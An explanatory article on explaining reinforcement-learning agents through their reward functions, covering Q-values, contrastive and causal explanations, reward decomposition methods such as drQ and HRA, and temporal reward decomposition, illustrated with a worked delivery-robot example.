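# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents from their rewards: what access to the reward function makes possible

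## What does it mean to explain an agent's choice by its reward?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a warehouse or a road network, and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training changes the agent to increase the expected sum of its rewards. The reward function is the rule that produces the rewards. A person often writes it by hand, for example by giving points for finishing and subtracting points for each second taken or each thing broken.

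Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to tell people why an agent did one thing and not another. Surprisingly few methods explain an action by saying that the agent expected more reward from it, though this seems the obvious explanation, since training pushes the agent towards reward. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field and from neighbouring work. Among methods that explain a single action, Saulières counts 54 that point to features of the agent's situation, such as the part of a game screen that mattered most. The survey also counts 31 that point to what the agent could expect to happen next, only 10 of which cite reward.

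### A robot with two routes

The usual mathematical description of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, define it by these parts:

- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
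- a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, the expected immediate reward for that step;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

For example, a delivery robot with a parcel at a loading bay chooses once between two routes. Its reward is +10 for delivery, −1 for each step and −20 for a slip. The short route takes 2 steps over a wet floor, with a 0.2 chance of one slip, after which the robot still delivers. The long route takes 5 steps with no chance of a slip. Rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$), which is fine because the task ends after a few steps.

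On the short route the robot collects 10 − 2 = 8 if it stays upright and 8 − 20 = −12 if it slips. The average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−12) = 4. The long route always yields 10 − 5 = 5.

The numbers 4 and 5 are Q-values. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. For an optimal policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

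$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

An action's Q-value is an average over the states the action might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Each state contributes the reward for reaching it plus the discounted value of the best action available from there. The value of an action therefore depends on the values of later actions, which depend in turn on those of still later ones. The robot has only one real choice to make, so here the equation just adds up the discounted rewards for each step. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the robot takes the long route.

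It is correct to say that the robot chooses the long route because its Q-value is 5 and the short route's is 4, but this doesn't tell an observer why the values differ. Someone who had watched ten runs over the short route would have seen about eight quick, clean deliveries, each with a higher return than the long route ever gives, and could reasonably think the robot was making a mistake. Worse, quite different rewards can produce the same Q-values. If the floor were dry but the designers subtracted 4 from the reward for disturbing people in the short corridor, the short route's value would still be 10 − 2 − 4 = 4. The robot would make the same choice, but the reason would have nothing to do with slipping.

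Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism of Q-values in general. A Q-value reduces everything the agent can expect to a single number, which is all the agent needs to act. Their example is a robot that takes a detour because it loses reward for being near stairs. It would be true to tell a user that the detour has higher expected utility, but the user could do little with that explanation. A user who learns that the robot is avoiding the stairs can block them off.

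### What an explanation can cite

If the totals are not enough to explain a choice, the explanation has to include something that determines them. Nashed and colleagues find that existing methods cite four kinds of thing: state features, rewards, transitions, and future states with their values. The robot's choice can be explained in each of these ways.

- *State features.* The robot went long because the floor on the short route is wet.
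- *Rewards.* It went long because a slip costs 20. At any cost below 15 the short route would have come out ahead.
- *Transitions.* It went long because the chance of a slip is 0.2. Below 0.15 it would have gone short.
- *Future states and values.* It went long because the short route can end in a fall, and a run with a fall in it totals −12.

All four are true together, but testing them involves imagining different changes. To test a claim about state features, one keeps the policy fixed, puts the agent in a different state (a dry floor, say) and looks at what it does. To test a claim about rewards or transitions, one keeps the agent in the same state, changes the rules of its world, and works out what the best policy would then have been. This second test requires access to the rules, and Nashed and colleagues point out that a neural network trained to act does not expose them in any readable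 form. They note that one could run the calculation on the network's internals, but probably could not turn the result into terms a person would understand.

That may partly explain why state features dominate Saulières's count, since anyone who can run the network can look for them. But Baier, Keane and colleagues observe in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that attributing an action to features of the input does not show how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective. A heat map over the robot's camera image might highlight the wet patch, but it would look the same whether the robot was avoiding a fall or keeping wheel marks off a freshly mopped floor.

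None of the four kinds of explanation covers what happens after the choice. If the robot does take the short route and falls, its reward function can explain why it chose that route but not why it fell, since the fall was due to chance.

### Why this and not that

Someone who asks why an agent took the long route usually wants to know why it took that route *rather than the short one*. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls what happened the fact and the alternative that didn't happen the foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) introduces his account to AI researchers. A good answer has to cite a difference between the fact and the foil. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either choice equally well.

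"To deliver the parcel" doesn't explain the robot's choice of route either, even though that is what the robot is for and delivery is the largest positive number in its reward function. Both routes end in delivery, so the 10 appears in both sums and cancels. The 10 does explain why the robot went at all, where the foil is staying in the bay and earning nothing. An explainer asked about the short route has to talk about steps and slips.

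"To deliver the parcel" is also a teleological explanation, one that explains an action by the end it serves. A mechanistic explanation cites what came before the action and triggered it. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with another door: it opened because she kicked it, or she opened it to let her friends in. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an explanation system for self-driving cars that gives both kinds in one conversation. When a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, the system answers, "To decrease the time to reach the goal." When the passenger asks why that was faster, it answers that the other vehicle is slower and braking. The system builds the first answer from the car's rewards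 and the second from the movements of other vehicles.

Explaining a choice by its reward is teleological, because it cites the end the choice serves. Such explanations are attractive because ends tend to stay the same when circumstances change. If the long route is closed, the robot will take the short one, since 4 is still better than nothing. An observer can predict this from knowing what the robot gains and loses, but not from knowing only that it turns left when the floor is wet.

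Whether a counterfactual explanation shows the purpose of an action also depends on what it changes. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues give the example of a car that stops for pedestrians. "If they had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" changes the cause and leaves out the purpose. Changing the action instead shows why the car stopped: "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit them." Comparing Q-values also changes the action, since it compares what the agent did with what would have followed had it done something else.

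How far a reward counts as a purpose is less settled than this suggests. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats rewards as a proxy for goals, but adds that in most cases they are an incomplete explanation alone because they are not attached to variables. A reward of −20, for example, does not explain a choice unless the reader also knows that it is the penalty for slipping. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) study the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising expected reward, and they treat the agent's goals separately from its designer's. The two coincide for the delivery robot because the example stipulates a policy that is optimal for the reward, but they may differ for an agent produced by real training. The learned goal is whatever the trained agent's behaviour actually aims at. An explanation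 that quotes the designer's training reward gives the agent's reason only if the learned goal matches that reward.

### What "because" commits one to

Every explanation above contains a "because", and a structural causal model is a way to make it precise. The version that Nashed and colleagues use has three parts: a context, made up of the background conditions that stay fixed; the variables that might count as causes, along with those they affect; and a set of equations that determines each of these variables from the others and the context. The person who builds the model decides what goes into the context. In their example of a house fire, oxygen was necessary, but people who ask what caused the fire aren't looking for that answer, so oxygen goes into the context.

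For the robot, let $d$ be the pay for delivery, $c$ the cost of a step, $k$ the cost of a slip and $p$ the chance of one. Leave the lengths of the routes and the discount in the context. The equations are

$$Q_{\text{short}} = d - 2c - pk, \qquad Q_{\text{long}} = d - 5c,$$

and the robot takes whichever route has the larger value. One can now change a variable and read off the consequence. Raise the step cost from 1 to 2, and the short route is worth 2 and the long route 0, so the robot goes short. The low price of a step is thus also part of why it went long, which few people would guess from watching it avoid a wet floor. Formal tests of causation start from models like this one and add conditions on which changes count.

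This model describes the computation behind the choice. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) also models the world the agent moves in. It separates three levels: seeing (what can we learn from an observation?), doing (what if the car brakes hard?) and imagining (did the hard braking prevent the accident?). It puts "why?" at the third level, because the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen. Data from the first two levels do not in general settle such a question, so a record of what the agent did, however long, may not contain the answer.

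### What the explainer can see

The robot example is invented, so every detail of it is known, but real explainers have less information. Reward access is how much of the reward an explainer can see, and it strongly affects which of the explanations above the explainer can give.

| What the explainer has | What that amounts to for the robot |
|---|---|
| Behaviour only | It takes the long route, every time |
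| A policy open to queries | Also what it would do on a dry floor, or with a corridor blocked |
| Q-values or network weights | 5 and 4, or the network that computes them |
| Reward values on visited steps | −1, −1, −1, −1, +9 |
| The whole reward function | The number for any step, including slips that never happened |
| Its labelled components | Which part of each number is for delivery, time or damage |

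The first three rows contain no reward function, but much can still be explained without one. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) presents a method that needs only a policy it can query. The method maps the connected region of states around the agent's current state in which the action stays the same, and it finds the smallest changes of state that would alter the action. For the robot, it might find that a dry floor would lead to the short route. This result is exact and useful for debugging, but it does not identify the purpose of the robot's choice.

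The fourth row is more misleading than it looks. The rewards on the long route correctly add up to 5, but they don't include the penalty of 20 that decided the choice, because the robot never takes the step that incurs it. An explanation based only on this log would show the robot losing reward at every step and collecting some at the end, which makes the long route look like a mistake. The problem gets worse as agents get better, since a competent agent rarely incurs the penalties that most shape its behaviour.

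Records from training help, because the robot presumably slipped a few times while learning. Alabdulkarim and colleagues use such records to train a separate model for each source of reward while the agent itself trains. Each model learns how strongly its source bears on each state and action. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that no general method can recover an agent's intended outcomes after ordinary training if nobody collected the information along the way.

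An explainer with the whole reward function can look up the penalty for a slip directly, but can't reproduce the choice from the reward alone, because the 0.2 probability is in the transitions. The function may also return only totals, such as −21 for a step with a slip in it, without showing what makes up the 21. Labelling the parts of the reward provides that information. In the self-driving system above, the reward is a list of named entries, such as the time taken to reach the destination, so the car's answer can refer to time. Most methods that explain by reward depend on such names. In Saulières's count, 8 of the 10 split the reward into labelled parts. The simplest way to use these parts is the reward difference explanation, which compares two actions part by part.

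## How does splitting a known reward into parts explain a choice?

An action's value is a sum of expected rewards, so one can explain the action by listing the terms that matter most. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how short such a list can be while still proving that the chosen action is the best one. Reward difference explanations, which came about ten years later, answer the narrower question of why the agent chose one action rather than another. The two methods give noticeably different answers for the delivery robot.

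### Counting visits

Khan and colleagues start from another way of writing a policy's value. Instead of adding up rewards step by step, one can work out how often the agent will visit each state and multiply that number by the reward there:

$$V^\pi(s_0)=\sum_{s}\lambda^\pi_{s_0}(s)\,R(s,\pi(s))$$

Here $\lambda^\pi_{s_0}(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted, for an agent that starts in $s_0$ and follows policy $\pi$. A problem can have millions of states, but its reward usually depends on a few variables. Khan and colleagues therefore group all the states in which a reward variable has the same value. Each group contributes one term to the sum, its visit count times its reward.

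A minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of these terms that proves the action is optimal. The test for sufficiency replaces the reward in every term outside the set with the lowest reward that variable can give. If the total still exceeds the value of every other action, the set is sufficient, because the action would be optimal even in the worst case for the omitted terms.

The robot has three reward variables: delivery (10 or 0), time (always −1) and damage (0 or −20). On the long route it delivers once and takes five steps without slipping. With no terms in the explanation, the worst-case total is 0 − 5 − 100 = −105. Adding the term for undamaged steps raises this to −5, and adding the term for delivery raises it to 5. That beats the short route's 4, so the explanation needs both terms. Khan and colleagues turn each term into a sentence with a template. For the robot, the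 sentences would be roughly "The long route leads to 'no damage' about 5 times, more than any other action" and "The long route leads to 'delivered' about once, as often as any other action."

Neither sentence quite answers a question about the short route. The list includes delivery even though both routes deliver, and the long route has more undamaged steps than the short one (5 against 1.8) mostly because it has more steps.

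Still, the lists were short in both of Khan and colleagues' tests. The first test used a system that recommends pairs of elective courses to students at the University of Waterloo, with the students' chances estimated from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. The reward depended on two degree requirements, each either met or not, which made four possible terms. One term was enough in 134 starting states, and two were enough in the other 48. The second test is more informative because it had 19 possible terms. It used a system that prompts people with dementia through washing their hands. Across 382 random starting states, the lists never needed more than 6 terms, and in 355 of those states they needed 4 or fewer. The lists tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. In the course adviser, the second-best action was worth 46% of the best on average where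 one term was enough, and 81% where two were needed.

Khan and colleagues also prove that the explanation stays the same when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same constant added to it. This helps with debugging, because if the explanation changes, the designer knows that something other than the scale of the rewards has changed. But the proof relies on the visit counts adding up to the same total under every policy, as they do when a task always runs for a fixed number of steps. The robot's task ends on delivery, so the total depends on the route. If the designer subtracts 1 from the reward for every step, the short route loses 2 and the long one loses 5, so the robot switches to the short route and the old explanation no longer applies.

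Students who tried the course adviser often asked why one choice was better than another, especially when they had preferred the other. Khan and colleagues extended the system to show the same terms for both choices. This helps, but the terms that prove an action optimal may not be the ones that differ between the two actions, as with the robot's delivery term.

### Comparing two actions part by part

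Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, begin with the comparison instead. Suppose the reward is a sum of labelled components, $R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a)$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the Q-value divides in the same way:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

Each $Q^\pi_c$ is the future reward of type $c$ that the agent can expect. All the components refer to the same policy and the same future; they just count different things in it. The reward difference explanation for preferring $a_1$ to $a_2$ is then the list of differences

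$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2),$$

which one can draw as a bar chart with one bar for each component. For the robot it looks like this:

| | Delivery | Time | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Short route | 10 | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| Difference | 0 | −3 | +4 | +1 |

The robot loses 3 points of reward for time to avoid losing an expected 4 for damage. The delivery reward is the same for both options, so it cancels out. If the 4 had been a penalty for disturbing people in a dry corridor, it would appear under a different label.

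Three bars are easy to read, but the reward for the video game Dota 2, an example that Juozapaitis and colleagues give, adds up more than ten types. They therefore define their own minimal sufficient explanation, which has two halves. Let $d$ be the total disadvantage of $a_1$, the sum of the sizes of all the negative bars. The positive half is the smallest set of components whose combined advantage exceeds it:

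$$\text{MSX}^+=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

One can find this set by adding positive bars from the largest down until they outweigh $d$. The negative half shows why none of those reasons could be left out. Let $v$ be the sum of the bars in $\text{MSX}^+$ without the smallest of them. Then

$$\text{MSX}^-=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c>v.$$

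For the robot, the long route's disadvantages total $d=3$. Its advantage in damage alone outweighs that, so damage is the critical reason for choosing the long route. Removing damage from the critical reasons leaves an advantage of $v=0$. The route's disadvantage in time exceeds that, so time is the critical reason against it.

The second formula is more useful when there are more bars. For example, a robot's differences might be damage +4, disturbance +3, door use +1, time −5 and energy −1. The disadvantages add up to 6, so damage alone isn't enough to outweigh them, but damage and disturbance together make 7. Without disturbance the advantage would be only 4, and time alone exceeds that. The explanation is therefore "less damage and less disturbance, in spite of the time", which leaves out door use and energy.

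Khan and colleagues' method gives longer explanations because it assumes the worst about everything it omits. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the disadvantages the agent predicted, so the positive half of the robot's explanation contains damage but not delivery. However, their explanation shows only that the long route beats the short one, while Khan and colleagues' shows that the long route beats every alternative.

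### Why the learning rule matters

One can work out the robot's components by hand. Most agents have to learn them, and some learning rules produce components that don't describe what the agent will do. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three rules. Each moves the estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ a little towards the target

$$r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a'),$$

where $r_c$ is the reward of type $c$ that the agent just received, $s'$ is the state it reached and $a'$ is an action in that state. The rules differ only in $a'$:

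- **HRA** (hybrid reward architecture) uses the action that is best for component $c$ alone.
- **drSARSA** uses the action the agent really takes next in training, including the random actions it takes to explore.
- **drQ** (decomposed reward Q-learning) uses the action with the highest total over all components.

To see the effect, start the robot one step further back, in a hallway that leads to the loading bay, and let that extra step cost 1. Suppose that in training the robot explores by taking the short route one time in ten. The rules then settle on these values for walking to the bay:

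| Rule | Delivery | Time | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 10 | −3 | 0 | 7 |
| drSARSA | 10 | −5.7 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
| drQ | 10 | −6 | 0 | 4 |

HRA's time component is the value of continuing by the short route, and its damage component is the value of continuing by the long one. Their total of 7 would require a route that is both quick and safe, and there isn't one. This error can lead to bad choices as well as misleading explanations. Suppose the robot could instead hand the parcel to a colleague in the hallway for a guaranteed reward of 5. It should do so, because walking on is worth only 4, but with HRA's estimate of 7 it would walk on.

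The drSARSA values are consistent with each other, but they describe the robot in training. Designers usually switch exploration off after training. The finished robot then never takes the short route, so the −0.4 for damage comes from a risk it no longer takes. Exploring less doesn't solve the problem, because a comparison needs accurate values for the actions the agent doesn't prefer, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

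Only drQ gives the reward components to expect from what the finished robot will do. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the agent keeps its values in a table and meets the usual conditions for Q-learning, which are that it tries every action in every state infinitely often and that its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. Early in training, the action with the highest total value keeps changing, so the target for each component changes too. But the drQ updates add up to ordinary Q-learning on the total, which is known to converge. Once the totals are accurate enough, the best action in each state stops changing (barring exact ties), and from then on the updates estimate each component's value under a fixed policy. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, for which Juozapaitis and colleagues had to rely on experiments.

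The choice of $a'$ also comes up in work that is not about explanation. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares HRA's rule with that of RD², a method that, like drQ, picks the next action by the sum of the components.

### Two case studies

Cliffworld is a grid with cliffs, gold bars, a monster and two treasures, small enough to calculate the correct components exactly and compare them with the learned ones. The neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA both learned the best policy, and their components were almost exactly right. HRA did not learn the best policy, and its components stayed far from the true values of its own policy.

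The bars showed why. In the cell directly below the larger treasure, the HRA agent pushed right against a wall until time ran out, when it should have gone up. Its treasure component was about the same for every action, since the agent could still collect the treasure after bumping into the wall. Its gold component was lowest for going up, because reaching the treasure ends the episode and the agent can no longer collect gold. The sum of the components therefore counted both the gold and the treasure for an agent that stayed where it was, which is the same error as in the hallway, except that this agent learned it by itself.

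In Lunar Lander the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it softly. The reward includes +100 for landing, −100 for crashing, a penalty for using fuel, and several shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning towards the real aim. Here they depend on the craft's angle, speed and distance from the pad, and on whether its legs touch the ground. The agents trained with drQ and drSARSA landed safely and would have looked fine to anyone watching. Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the danger of crashing to dominate near the pad, but the minimal sufficient explanation there consisted of speed and distance from the pad. The rewards for landing and crashing hardly affected most decisions.

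This is useful for a designer to know, because an agent that follows the shaping rewards might behave badly where those rewards diverge from the real aim. The designer probably couldn't learn it from the total.

The HRA agent preferred to crash because ending the episode early let it escape penalties. Just before one crash, it chose to do nothing rather than fire the main engine, and the bars showed that doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel use, speed and instability. The bars also showed that training had gone wrong, because HRA predicted large positive values for components that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive errors early on, which grew because the network learns from its own predictions. The fault would not have been visible in the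 total alone, since a total can be positive or negative.

These are demonstrations by experts on agents they had built. They show that the bars can reveal faults, but user studies are needed to test whether other people read the bars correctly.

Drawing the bars for a robot arm or a car requires an extra step, because its actions are continuous quantities such as torque and can't all be listed. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) extends the method to actor-critic training, in which one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates their value. It also defines influence, a measure of how much each reward component affects the agent's decisions. Decomposition makes learning harder, because the agent must learn many value functions instead of one.

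### The total does not fix the parts

So far the labels have come with the reward. An explainer who knows only the total reward for every possible step can't work them out. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, point out that any reward has an "endless array" of decompositions. Any parts that add up to the reward are a valid decomposition, including useless ones such as $n$ equal shares, or all of the reward in one component and zero in the rest.

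Useless splits are easy to spot, but misleading ones may not be. Take the robot's reward, add a bonus of 5 for choosing the long route to the component called "time", and subtract the same 5 from the component called "damage". The two changes cancel, so every step still earns exactly the same total. The robot's training, its Q-values and its behaviour all stay the same. The explanation does not:

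| Long minus short | Delivery | Time | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0 | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| After moving 5 | 0 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

The critical reason for the long route is now time, and the critical reason against it is damage. A reader would conclude that the robot takes the long route to save time and accepts some damage in exchange. No amount of data about the robot's behaviour or its total reward could reveal the mistake, because both versions fit all of it perfectly. The split can be changed in the same way by any amount at any step.

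Here the error is obvious to anyone who reads the code, since a time component shouldn't give a bonus for the slower route. It would be harder to notice in a reward with a dozen terms and names like "efficiency" or "comfort". The two versions also behave differently when someone changes one part. Halving the original damage component raises the short route's value to 6, so the robot takes it. If the relabelled component is halved instead, the robot stays on the long route, which is worth 7.5 against 6 for the short one. The labels are informative if they match quantities that the designers set, or could change, separately.

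Even with accurate labels, designers must choose how finely to divide the reward. If they split damage into repairs to the robot (+2) and broken parcels (+2), the largest bar on the chart becomes time, at −3, and it takes both damage components to outweigh it. Juozapaitis and colleagues faced this choice in Lunar Lander and divided a single shaping reward into four. If they had kept it as one reward, they would still have found that shaping dominated, but not that speed and distance were responsible.

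*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to divide the reward into parts. The agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks. Its reward penalises errors in the water levels of the two lower tanks and, lightly, abrupt changes in the pumps. The language model reads the code for the reward, decides which parts are meaningful and rewrites the code to return each one separately. At one point the level in one of the lower tanks moves away from its target before approaching it, which looks like a mistake. When Kim and colleagues simulated the opposite behaviour, that tank improved at once but the other got worse. Giving each tank its own bar shows this trade-off, which a single bar for "accuracy" would have hidden.

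A program can check that the rewritten parts add up to the original reward. The robot's relabelled components would pass that check, so somebody still has to judge whether each name accurately describes its component.

Grimm and Singh look for a rule that splits the reward without a person choosing the parts. They want components that an agent can obtain independently, so that pursuing one brings in as little as possible of the others, while each remains worth pursuing. In a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner, their method can learn one component for each corner, though some training runs lumped several corners together. This split is sensible for a map, but the method wouldn't recover the robot's labels. It gives each component a positive fraction of the reward in a state, so it can't separate the robot's final +9 into +10 for delivery and −1 for time. It also doesn't name the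 components.

### When the reward arrives

Splitting the reward by time avoids the labelling problem, since nobody has to decide at which step a reward arrives. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, call this temporal reward decomposition. Their example is a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, one after another, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying down is worth 3.52 and flying up 3.26. The expected discounted rewards, step by step, are

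$$\text{down: }[0,\;0.95,\;0.90,\;0.86,\;0.81]\qquad\text{up: }[0,\;0,\;0,\;0,\;3.26].$$

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, and the drone flies down only because the coins come sooner. A reward difference explanation with components for coins and treasure would show +3.52 and −3.26, which would make it look as if the drone preferred coins to treasure. But if the chest were as close as the first coin, the drone would fly up.

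Towers and colleagues get these lists by changing a neural network to output each of the next $N$ expected rewards separately, plus a final number for all later rewards. The outputs add up to the Q-value, but the Q-value alone doesn't determine the list. In training, the target for the reward five steps ahead is the network's own prediction, made one step later, of the reward four steps ahead. When they trained the network only to get the sum right, it did not learn the correct list.

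They retrained existing agents for three Atari games in this way, and the new agents scored about as well as the old ones. In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps, which fits how often it can shoot. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they compared firing with doing nothing. The agent predicted a similar reward for both, slightly later if it did nothing, and its predictions after that were the same. So the choice hardly mattered, because an agent that didn't fire now would probably fire a moment later.

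The delivery robot shows what time adds to labels. Suppose that any slip on the short route happens on the first step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +9 |
| Short route | −5 | +9 | | | |
| Difference | +4 | −10 | −1 | −1 | +9 |

The delivery reward, which cancelled in the comparison by component, now appears as a loss at step 2 and a gain at step 5. Without discounting, the delay does not lower the long route's return. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would lower that return by about 2.4, and the robot would take the short route. The delivery bar would become negative, and an explainer who had only the components might well wonder whether the long route sometimes loses the parcel.

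One can of course split by label and by time together. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, write the value as

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\sum_c \mathbb{E}\big[r_{h,c}\,\big|\,s,a,\pi\big],$$

where $r_{h,c}$ is the reward of type $c$ after $h$ steps. Their method also learns these numbers for actions that the policy would not choose, which a comparison requires. It works for events as well as rewards, so it could give the chance of a slip at each step.

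An explanation can list only so many steps, and what it leaves out may be large. Ruggeri and colleagues show that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the part of an action's value beyond step $H$ is at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. The Atari agents that Towers and colleagues retrained used a discount factor of 0.99 and listed 40 steps, so the bound is about 67, and the largest possible value is 100. The agents' final output, which covers everything after step 40, could therefore hold most of an action's value without showing when it arrives.

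Kim and colleagues avoid retraining by running a simulator forward from the action in question and recording the rewards along the most probable future. This takes less computation, but Ruggeri and colleagues object to relying on the most probable future when outcomes are uncertain. In the robot example, the robot doesn't slip in the most probable run over the short route, so an explanation based on that run would show no damage on either route and no reason to take the long one.

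### Linking parts of the reward to habits

These methods all explain one choice at a time. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, where designers keep the reward components separate and let a user set their weights, people may also want to know which of the agent's recurring behaviors serve which objective. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) investigates this by removing behaviors and retraining.

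One method records an expert agent under a given set of reward weights, cuts the recordings into 20-step pieces and groups similar pieces into clusters. It then trains a stand-in for the expert on all the recordings, and further agents on recordings with one cluster missing. If an agent trained without a cluster does better than the stand-in on one objective and worse on the other, the missing behaviour was probably part of how the expert traded them off.

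One of their agents is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with rewards for speed and for saving energy. With equal weights, the stand-in earned 1781 for speed and 2129 for saving energy. Without one cluster, it earned 2387 and 1813. In the recordings, that cluster consists of small, slow hops, so it makes sense that removing it made the runner faster and more wasteful. The paper's discussion section describes this result the wrong way round, but its table and its pictures of the hops agree. Removing a cluster of longer strides instead lowered the speed reward to 1273 and raised the energy reward to 2360.

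Other results are less clear. When the weights favoured speed by three to one, removing any of HalfCheetah's six clusters changed each return by less than 5%. In a task with a four-legged robot, removing one cluster lowered both returns. Rajapakse and colleagues note that the behaviour could have served both objectives, or the remaining recordings could have been too poor to learn from. Some of what the method attributes to the expert's habits may also come from errors in the stand-in's copying. With the weights three to one in favour of saving energy, the stand-in's speed return was already 11% below the expert's, and removing a cluster lowered it by at most another 16%.

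## How can one test whether a reward caused an action?

A reward difference explanation lists what the agent expects to gain and lose, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have acted differently under another reward. The direct test is to change the reward, solve the problem again and see whether the action changes. Nashed and colleagues built their framework around this test. Their journal article extends an earlier version, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022).

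When the agent has only one choice to make, the bars are enough to show whether a reward caused the action. The delivery robot's long route is better by 1 overall, because it is 4 better on damage and 3 worse on time. The robot would therefore switch routes if the slip penalty fell by more than a quarter, to below 15, or if the step cost rose by more than a third.

This shortcut fails when a new reward changes later choices too. For example, the robot in the hallway can hand the parcel to a colleague for a guaranteed 5 or walk on to the bay, which is worth 4, so it hands the parcel over. The damage bar for this choice is zero, because a robot that walked on would take the long route and wouldn't slip. Scaling the bar leaves it at zero, so by the shortcut, the slip penalty has no effect on the choice. But if we cut the penalty from 20 to 5 and solve the problem again, the short route is worth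 10 − 2 − 1 = 7, walking on is worth 6, and the robot keeps the parcel. The original penalty did affect the choice, because it ruled out the short route, which would have made walking on better than handing the parcel over.

### The calculation as a causal model

Nashed and colleagues treat the calculation of the policy as a structural causal model. Its variables are the rewards, the transition probabilities, the value of each state and the action taken in each state. Its equations are the ones a solver uses: the Bellman equation for the values and the rule that the agent takes the action with the highest value. The discount factor is part of the context. Changing the slip penalty in this model changes the robot's calculation but not how slippery the floor is.

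One can draw the model as a graph with an arrow from each variable to whatever depends on it. In a layered graph, every arrow leads from one layer to the next. For the robot in the hallway, the main layers are:

- **Layer 0:** the action in the hallway
- **Layer 1:** the values of handing over the parcel and of walking on
- **Layer 2:** the value of being at the loading bay
- **Layer 3:** the values of the two routes
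- **Layer 4:** the rewards and slip probability on those routes

Future values influence present ones, so the slip penalty in layer 4 affects the hallway through the layers between. The exact algorithm traces this influence in the opposite direction, from the present to the future. It finds which values in layer 1 cause the action, then which values in layer 2 cause those, and so on.

### What counts as a cause

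The simplest definition of a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Halpern and Pearl discuss a well-known counterexample in *Causes and Explanations*. Two fires are heading for a house, and fire A arrives first and burns it down. Fire A is the cause, even though fire B would have destroyed the house if fire A had not.

In the same way, either of two rewards can be enough on its own to produce a choice. Suppose the short route also runs through a busy corridor, where the robot loses 5 for disturbing people. The short route is then worth 10 − 2 − 4 − 5 = −1, against 5 for the long one. Removing only the slip penalty raises the short route's value to 3, and removing only the disturbance penalty raises it to 4, so the robot still takes the long route in both cases. By the simple definition, neither penalty caused its choice.

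Halpern and Pearl's solution is to allow changes to other variables first, within limits. In the version that Nashed and colleagues use, the value of a variable (or of several together) is a *weak cause* of an action if it meets these conditions:

- The variable has that value, and the agent takes the action.
- There is a contingency, meaning a set of changes to other variables, under which changing the candidate's value changes the action.
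- The contingency doesn't change the action, in whole or in part, while the candidate keeps its actual value.

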